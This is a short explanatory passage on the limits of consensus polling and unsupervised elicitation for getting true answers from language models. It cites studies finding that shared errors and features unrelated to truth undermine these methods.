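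Shared errors weaken any method that rewards answers for being predictable from other answers. If two models have learned the same myth, one model's false answer helps predict the other's. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method, polling many answers. Across five benchmarks, polling did not consistently improve accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation.

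Labels can also be predictable from one another because of a feature unrelated to truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) labels examples without human answers by searching for labels that a model can predict from one another. Giving every example the same label would meet this goal but be useless, so the method also requires the labels to be logically consistent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods for training without reliable human answers on data with prominent features other than truth. All of them did worse, and combining several predictors only partly helped. In real use, there are no correct answers to compare against, so such failures could go unnoticed.
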